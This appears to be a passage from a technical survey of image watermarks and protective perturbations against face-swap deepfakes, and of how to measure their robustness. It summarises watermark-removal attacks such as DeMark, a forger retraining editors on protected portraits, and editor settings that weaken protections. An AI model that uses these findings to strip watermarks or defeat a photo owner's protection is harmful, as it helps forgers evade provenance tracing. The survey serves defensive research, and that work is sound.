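Face-swapping software can damage a watermark unintentionally. *Mutual Effects of Face-Swap Deepfakes and Digital Watermarking* reports that several swapping programs change the whole picture, damaging even watermarks far from the face. Programs that edit only the face preserve background watermarks better. Marking only the background would allow a stronger watermark without making the face look worse, but it doesn't reliably protect the watermark from face swapping.

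Raising the watermark's strength doesn't reliably help either. With some programs, a stronger mark survived less well and made the swap worse. Other programs smoothed out weak marks. A designer would have to test several strengths against several programs, because the best strength for one may be a poor choice for another.

*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) warns that general image editing with a diffusion model can also erase invisible watermarks designed to withstand ordinary processing.

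*DEMARK* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents DeMark, a tool built to remove watermarks without the watermarking model or access to its detector. Across eight watermarking schemes, including MBRS, it cut average detection from 100% to 32.9% while keeping the pictures natural-looking. It does not aim to keep them identical to the originals, so it suits a forger who only needs a believable picture.

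The team tried three defences. Processing the pictures with super-resolution software, which normally sharpens and enlarges them, lowered detection from 29.7% to 12.1%. Sparser watermarks and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, raised detection only from 25.1% to 35.8% on average. Jia and colleagues also use sparser watermarks to survive the addition of a second watermark, so a design that resists one kind of damage may still be vulnerable to another.

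*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that all six removal attacks it examined left traces that a classifier could learn to detect. With one attack, the traces persisted after various kinds of further processing. An investigator might therefore discover that somebody had tampered with a picture, but the traces could not show whose picture it was because they would not restore the lost message.

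### Does removal take the protection, the message or both?

Purification software is meant to remove small perturbations from a picture before another program uses it. It could remove the protection, the message or both from a dual-purpose picture. No published test appears to have measured how purification affects both in the same picture.

Researchers usually test watermarks and deepfake-disrupting perturbations separately. Song and colleagues measure what happens to watermarks, while *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods of disrupting deepfakes. The benchmark includes JPEG compression and blurring, which earlier evaluations often neglected, but it does not measure message recovery. Combining results from such studies would be misleading, because a message may behave differently when it shares a perturbation budget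 with an attack.

The closest evidence comes from compression tests on the face-protection systems. Strong JPEG compression weakened DIP-Watermark's attack much more than its message, while Dual Defense lost some of its attack and some of its message. These results are only weak evidence about purification, because designers often train decoders to withstand compression, and purification tools change images less predictably.

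The message may be easier to preserve than the protection, because the owner controls the decoder and can retrain it or add error correction, but cannot change the forger's software to make it easier to disrupt. But if one fine pattern carries both, as in the Universal Secret Adversarial Perturbation, a tool that removes the pattern will probably remove both.

The two partial failures also have different consequences. Suppose someone cleans a protected portrait and uses it for a face swap. If only the message survives, the swap may look convincing, but the owner can still trace the source picture. If only the protection survives, the swap is spoiled, but nobody can tell where the picture came from. Averaging the two effects into one score would hide this difference.

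### Protection after the forger retrains

A forger can also leave the perturbation in place, collect protected portraits, and train the editing program on them until the perturbation no longer disrupts it. *Boosting Active Defense Persistence* tested this with the universal pattern CMUA. Retraining reduced CMUA's average success rate from 96.7% to 79.1% and made the outputs considerably less distorted.

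The perturbation proposed in the paper disrupts existing programs and also spoils the data for retraining. Before training, a forger normally uses a face detector, a program that finds the faces in each picture so that other software can crop and align them. If the detector misses a face or draws a box in the wrong place, the training set loses a face or gains a useless crop.

The design builds the perturbation in two stages. It first computes a disruptive pattern W that changes the features editing programs extract from a face. It then looks for places where W is weak and adds a second pattern there to mislead face detectors. The following mask sets how strongly the second pattern can act on each colour value:

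M = e^(−β|W|) if |W| < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ determines which values are weak enough to receive the second pattern. The exponential factor is meant to give more of that pattern to the weakest values, but with the published settings, a β of 0.4 and a budget of 0.05, it always lies between 0.98 and 1. The pattern's distribution therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold. The combined change must stay within 0.05, so the two purposes share one budget. The two patterns can overlap where the disruption is weak, unlike the poison and watermark that Zhu, Yu and Gao place on separate values.

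The next table shows how the threshold divides the strength. The columns for the editing programs HiSD, AttGAN and StarGAN give the share of portraits on which the disruption succeeded. The columns for the face detectors S3FD, DSFD and RetinaFace give the F1-score, which counts both missed faces and false detections against the detector. The score is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for complete failure, so lower is better for the owner.

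| Threshold | HiSD | AttGAN | StarGAN | S3FD | DSFD | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

At a threshold of 0.04, the second pattern badly misleads two detectors and barely weakens the disruption, but at 0.05 the disruption fails completely on two programs. Much of the disruption probably depends on colour values that W changes by nearly the full budget, and the higher threshold lets the second pattern change those values too. The usable range is so narrow that testing only 0.03 and 0.05 would miss the best setting.

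The perturbation is less effective against RetinaFace. Even at a strength of 0.04, the detector's F1-score was 0.77, and random noise alone lowered it to 0.85. A forger who used this detector could still collect many usable faces.

The retraining test compared the design with two disruption-only methods, CMUA and FOUND. For each method, the team retrained StarGAN and AttGAN on protected portraits only. The table gives the average structural similarity between the original portraits and the programs' output, where a lower value means more distortion.

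| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CMUA | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| FOUND | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Two-stage design | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Retraining reduced the distortion with CMUA and FOUND but increased it with the two-stage design. The FOUND result is less certain than the CMUA result because four of the paper's five values for FOUND on StarGAN after retraining are identical to its values for CMUA on a different set of photographs before retraining. This may be a copying error.

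The poisoned training set damaged the programs themselves, so StarGAN also made much worse pictures from unprotected portraits. The greater distortion therefore doesn't mean that the perturbation became more disruptive. A forger would notice the damage and could go back to the old copy of the program, which the perturbation still disrupts. The design would then have achieved its aim of making retraining useless.

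That result depends on how much of the forger's training data is protected. The poison has its best chance when every portrait in the training set is protected, and it would probably do less damage if most were clean. The paper also doesn't explain how pictures with missed or badly placed faces entered the training set, so it is hard to tell how closely the test resembles what a forger would do. A forger who switched to a different editing program might not need to retrain at all. In *Adaptive Equilibrium*'s comparison, this design disrupted almost no portraits edited with HiSD when Zheng, Wang and Guo created the perturbation without using that program.

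## How should a design with two purposes be measured?

Papers on dual-purpose perturbations usually report one average for each purpose, such as the share of face swaps spoiled and the share of message bits read correctly. These averages don't show how often a perturbation achieves both purposes on the same picture. The average for bits can also make a message look more reliable than it is, because one wrong bit may point to the wrong person.

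### Success on the same picture

Suppose a perturbation spoils the forgery for 90% of portraits, and the decoder recovers the message from 90%. Both purposes succeed on 90% of portraits if they fail on the same ones, but on only 80% if they never fail together. For success rates a and b, the joint rate is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. Independent failures would give a·b, or 81% here, but two signals that share one small budget are unlikely to fail independently.

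The table shows two imaginary designs with the same averages, each tested on 1,000 portraits.

| Outcome | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery spoiled and message read | 900 | 800 |
| Forgery spoiled, message lost | 0 | 100 |
| Forgery succeeds, message read | 0 | 100 |
| Forgery succeeds, message lost | 100 | 0 |

Experimenters should report the joint rate per picture, ideally with all four counts. Design A has the higher joint rate, but an owner who wants the message as a backup should prefer design B. With design A, the message is never readable when the forgery succeeds, which is when she needs it most.

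Both tests have to use the same copy of each picture. Testing the attack on a compressed copy and reading the message from the original gives a valid rate for each purpose but no joint rate. The joint rate is also less certain when fewer pictures are tested. If both purposes succeed on 90 of 100 portraits, the true joint rate could plausibly be between 83 and 94%.

Zhang and colleagues came close to a joint measure for Dual Defense by reporting bit accuracy separately for swaps that the attack failed to spoil. But bit accuracy is an average over bits, so it doesn't show how many of those swaps anyone could trace.

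### Whole messages and error correction

In one test of Dual Defense, the decoder read 99.6% of the bits in a 30-bit message correctly before a face swap and 92.3% afterwards. If errors are independent, the decoder recovers the whole message from about 89% of pictures before the swap (0.996³⁰) and about 9% afterwards (0.923³⁰).

Errors may also cluster in a few pictures. If the decoder read 85% of pictures perfectly and guessed every bit in the rest, bit accuracy would again be about 92%, but exact recovery would be 85% instead of 9%. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases by bit accuracy alone, so they need to count the fully recovered messages.

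*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarks, reports both the bit error rate and the word error rate, which counts a message as lost if any bit is wrong. Averaged over the attacks, *HiDDeN* lost over 99% of its messages on each of the five image collections compared. The bit error rate can still show differences between methods that hardly ever recover a whole message.

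Error correction uses some of the bits to repair others. The next table compares three ways to use 30 bits, assuming independent errors and standard BCH codes.

| Bits left for the identity | Possible identities | Wrong bits the code can repair | Messages recovered at 92.3% bit accuracy | Messages recovered at 99.6% bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0 | 9% | 89% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3 | 80% | over 99.9% |
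| 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 98% | over 99.9% |

An error-correcting code can therefore make an unreliable message useful, but the message can then distinguish far fewer identities. The code also helps little if the errors are concentrated in certain pictures, because it can't recover a message when every bit read from the picture is a guess.

Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, switched off error correction in the TrustMark watermark to measure its raw bit accuracy. This makes watermarks easier to compare, but an owner also needs to know how often the whole message is recovered with correction on. After one edit by an AI image editor, average bit accuracy was 86.9% for TrustMark's 100-bit message and 97.1% for the 64-bit message of another watermark, Robust-Wide. If bit errors were independent and uncorrected, the whole message would survive in about 15% of pictures with Robust-Wide and almost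 none with TrustMark.

### False matches

A platform can also tolerate errors by accepting any identity that agrees with the decoded string in at least 27 of 30 bits. At 92.3% bit accuracy, this would find the right person about 80% of the time. But some random strings will also come close enough to match.

For a given identity, one string agrees everywhere, 30 differ in one place, 435 in two and 4,060 in three. That makes 4,526 acceptable strings out of 2³⁰, so a random string matches with a probability of about 4.2 in a million. The risk is small if the platform only checks whether a picture belongs to Anna. If it searches a database of one million random identities, it should expect about four false matches per unmarked picture.

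The 15-bit code in the table has the same weakness. It accepts 4,526 strings for each of its 32,768 identities, so about 14% of random strings would decode to a valid identity. Longer messages greatly reduce this risk. With 64 bits and up to six errors allowed, the expected number of false matches in a database of one million is about 0.0000045.

Each comparison can have a false-match rate of at most one in 100 million if a search of one million identities is to produce a false match at most about 1% of the time. A 30-bit message then has to match perfectly, because allowing even one wrong bit raises the rate to 2.9 in 100 million. Abud and colleagues found that average detection of *HiDDeN*'s 30-bit messages was 82% at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 1% at a rate of one in 100 million.

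They calculated these rates by assuming that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses. To check this assumption, they decoded 100,000 unmarked photographs with TrustMark. The bits weren't perfectly random, but the calculated and measured detection rates differed only slightly for false-positive rates of 1% or less. Because 100,000 photographs are too few to confirm a rate of one in 100 million, a platform that relies on such a rate should leave a generous margin.

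AUROC, the usual measure for watermarks without a message, can also be high when a detector performs weakly at low false-alarm rates. If the scores of marked and unmarked pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.997 would find only about 57% of marked pictures at one false alarm per 10,000 unmarked pictures. With an AUROC of 0.951, it would find about 8%. The owner of a whole dataset can detect the watermark much more reliably by adding up the scores of many pictures.

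### Did the protection work?

Measuring protection is harder than checking a message, because an edited picture can differ from the expected result and still be useful to the forger. In Baek and colleagues' tests on DiffAE, a face editor, a protection called Latent Attack changed the edited picture about 12 times as much as another called NullSwap, measured by mean squared error. But Latent Attack mostly damaged the background and left the face recognisable, while NullSwap disrupted the person's identity much more.

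Editing programs also alter a person's identity by themselves. To allow for this, Baek and colleagues propose a calibrated score:

CIDR = 1 − D(x, G(x)) / D(x, G(x′))

D is the distance between two faces according to a recogniser, x the original portrait, x′ the protected one and G the editing program. If editing moves the face by 0.2 in the original portrait and by 0.4 in the protected one, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the protection added no distance.

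Tang and Bharati similarly put unprotected pictures through the same edits. On a scale of similarity to the original where 1 means unchanged content, unprotected pictures averaged 0.73 after one edit, and pictures protected by AdvDM, the strongest of four perturbations, averaged 0.27. The edit alone therefore lowered similarity by 0.27, and the protection lowered it by a further 0.46.

Many editors also start from random noise and produce a different result each time. *SPIN* (2026) compares edits of the clean and protected pictures made with the same instruction and the same noise, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise be mistaken for protection. This noise was not used to compute the perturbation; if it had been, the perturbation might work only for that particular run.

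Experiments in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) showed that a protective perturbation can make an editor follow its instructions more closely, which helps the forger. A test should therefore also check whether the forger got the requested edit. *Copying As Defense* (2026) does this with an edit success rate, alongside a measure of whether the face still matches.

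### A fair comparison

Adding a second signal usually increases the total distortion, so a fair comparison has to hold that total equal. Suppose an attack alone gives a PSNR of 36 dB and a watermark alone gives 42 dB. If the two signals are unrelated, their mean squared errors add up, and the combined PSNR is about 35 dB. At that PSNR, the attack alone could be about 12% stronger, and the watermark alone could be 2.2 times as strong. Comparing the combined design with these stronger single-purpose versions shows how much each purpose loses by sharing the total distortion.

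The design should also be compared with a simple combination of an existing attack and an existing watermark at the same total distortion, to show whether a specially designed encoder is worth building. Zhu and colleagues included such combinations when they tested IAP.

Methods tested at the same budget can still differ in other conditions. *Copying As Defense* compares methods at 12/255, but its own method ran for 1,000 optimisation steps and the others for 800. More steps can strengthen a perturbation without raising its budget, although the paper does report computing times. Picture size also affects results. In the WARP tests, the average bit error rate fell from 20.8% on pictures of 299 × 299 pixels to 14.7% on pictures of about 2040 × 1300. Most of the decoders shrink large pictures before reading them, which averages out some of the damage.

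Testing one setting of the two strengths shows only one possible compromise. A better test keeps the total perturbation at 35 dB, varies the watermark's share of the mean squared error from 0 to 100%, and plots attack success against exact message recovery. A design is better if its curve is higher throughout. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the owner's needs. A backdoor trigger needs a grid of training and test strengths instead, because the most effective training strength may lie in the middle of the range. Repeating the training several times would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

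Designers also need to test a perturbation against programs they didn't use to create it, and against different settings of the programs they did use. Baek and colleagues varied the number of steps in which DiffAE generates a picture. A standard PGD perturbation changed the edited picture by a mean squared error of 0.120 with 10 steps, but only 0.019 with 200. A forger could therefore weaken this protection by choosing a slower setting. *VOID* (2026) tests six ways of imitating pictures and finds that leading protections work well against some and poorly against others.

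Ordinary image processing can change which method looks best. On unaltered pictures, PGD caused 38% more distortion than a method called Disrupting against the face-swapping program SimSwap. After processing such as compression and blurring, PGD kept about 73% of its effect on average and Disrupting kept about 99%, so the two could end up about equal.

Results for different kinds of processing should be reported separately, because an average can hide large differences. In Tang and Bharati's tests, Robust-Wide had an average bit accuracy of 83%, but its accuracy was nearly perfect after compression, blurring and changes of brightness, and close to chance after cropping or mirroring.

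Resistance to a determined opponent needs a separate test. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) distinguishes between surviving routine processing and resisting someone who wants to remove the mark. In a test of a dual-purpose design, the opponent should know how the encoder works and have many protected pictures, but not the secret key. The opponent could then build a removal tool or retrain the editing program.

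The test should include tools aimed at each purpose. Abud and colleagues found that DiffPure, which was designed to remove adversarial perturbations, was relatively weak at removing watermarks. Testing with DiffPure alone might therefore make the message look safe when a dedicated watermark remover would erase it.

### How visible is the change?

PSNR treats all errors of the same size alike, wherever they occur. Structural similarity, or SSIM, instead compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. For noise that leaves a patch's average brightness unchanged, the SSIM of the patch is approximately

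SSIM = (2V + c) / (2V + N + c)

Here V is the variance of the original patch, N is the variance of the noise, and c is a constant, usually 58.5 for colour values from 0 to 255. Noise of eight levels has a variance of 64 and gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB in every patch. SSIM is 0.48 in a completely flat patch of sky and 0.99 in a detailed patch with a variance of 2,500. This fits how people see, since texture hides noise.

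SSIM usually averages over the whole picture, so a glaring mark that covers 1% of it may lower the score by only about 0.01. Both PSNR and SSIM compare two pictures position by position, so rotating a photograph slightly can give it a very poor score even though it looks almost the same to a person.

LPIPS compares two pictures by the features a trained neural network computes from them, and a lower value means a closer match. It often agrees with human judgement better than PSNR does. But an adversarial perturbation is meant to change what networks compute, so LPIPS can be high for a change that people barely see. An encoder trained to keep LPIPS low may also learn to make changes that people notice but that barely raise LPIPS.

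Protection papers use scores such as PSNR in two opposite ways, so a paper has to state which pictures it compares. A high PSNR between the original and the protected picture means the perturbation is hard to see, but a high PSNR between the edited versions of those two pictures means the perturbation had little effect on the edit. *SPIN* uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for both comparisons and reverses the desired direction for the second.

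Computed scores can't show whether people notice a change. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports a test in which 20 online participants judged how visible several protections were and, separately, how well they worked. There was a trade-off between the two. Participants picked out the most conspicuous pictures, which ranks the protections but doesn't show whether anyone would notice the least visible one without a comparison.

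A stricter test would show viewers an original and a protected picture in random order and ask which one had been changed. Viewers who guessed would be right about half the time. For a dual-purpose design, the protected picture must contain both signals, because two changes that are invisible separately may be visible together. Viewers could also judge the forgeries, since a face swap that causes errors in a face recogniser may still convince a person. The experiments on dual-purpose face protection seem to use only computed scores.

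### Current benchmarks

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to score both protection and message recovery on the same picture. Baek and colleagues test protective perturbations on eight editing programs but don't test message recovery. WARP tests watermarks against 34 attacks but doesn't measure whether the watermarks disrupt an editor. *Copying As Defense* uses two other protection benchmarks, InpaintGuardBench and BodyBench. BodyBench has synthetic full-body photographs with 15 requested edits each, such as changes of clothing.

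Tang and Bharati come closest. They test four protective perturbations and four watermarks under the same kinds of edits, but each picture carries only one of the two. They also try to put both on a common scale with a "protection survival ratio", which divides the score after editing by the score before. For watermarks the score is bit accuracy, so a ratio near 1 means the message survived. For perturbations the score is similarity to the original, which successful protection lowers.

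A high ratio is therefore good for a watermark and can be bad for a perturbation, but Tang and Bharati interpret it as robustness in both cases. After one edit, the ratio would be 0.73 for an unprotected picture and 0.31 for one protected by AdvDM, so the unprotected picture would appear better protected. Tang and Bharati avoid this mistake when they compare protected pictures directly with unprotected ones.

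WARP includes a test that could serve as a model. Abud and colleagues added a second watermark to pictures that already had one, using every suitable pair of methods, and then tried to detect the first. Most watermarks were fairly resistant to a second watermark from a different method but not to one from the same method. A similar grid could pair Tang and Bharati's four perturbations with their four watermarks. All 16 combinations would need the same total distortion, and both signals would have to be tested in every picture.

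Publishing results for individual pictures would let other researchers calculate joint rates. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks in generated images, describes a plan to release its scores in this form. For a dual-purpose design, the file would need columns only for the picture, the two strengths, the processing, the total distortion, whether the protection worked, and the decoded message.
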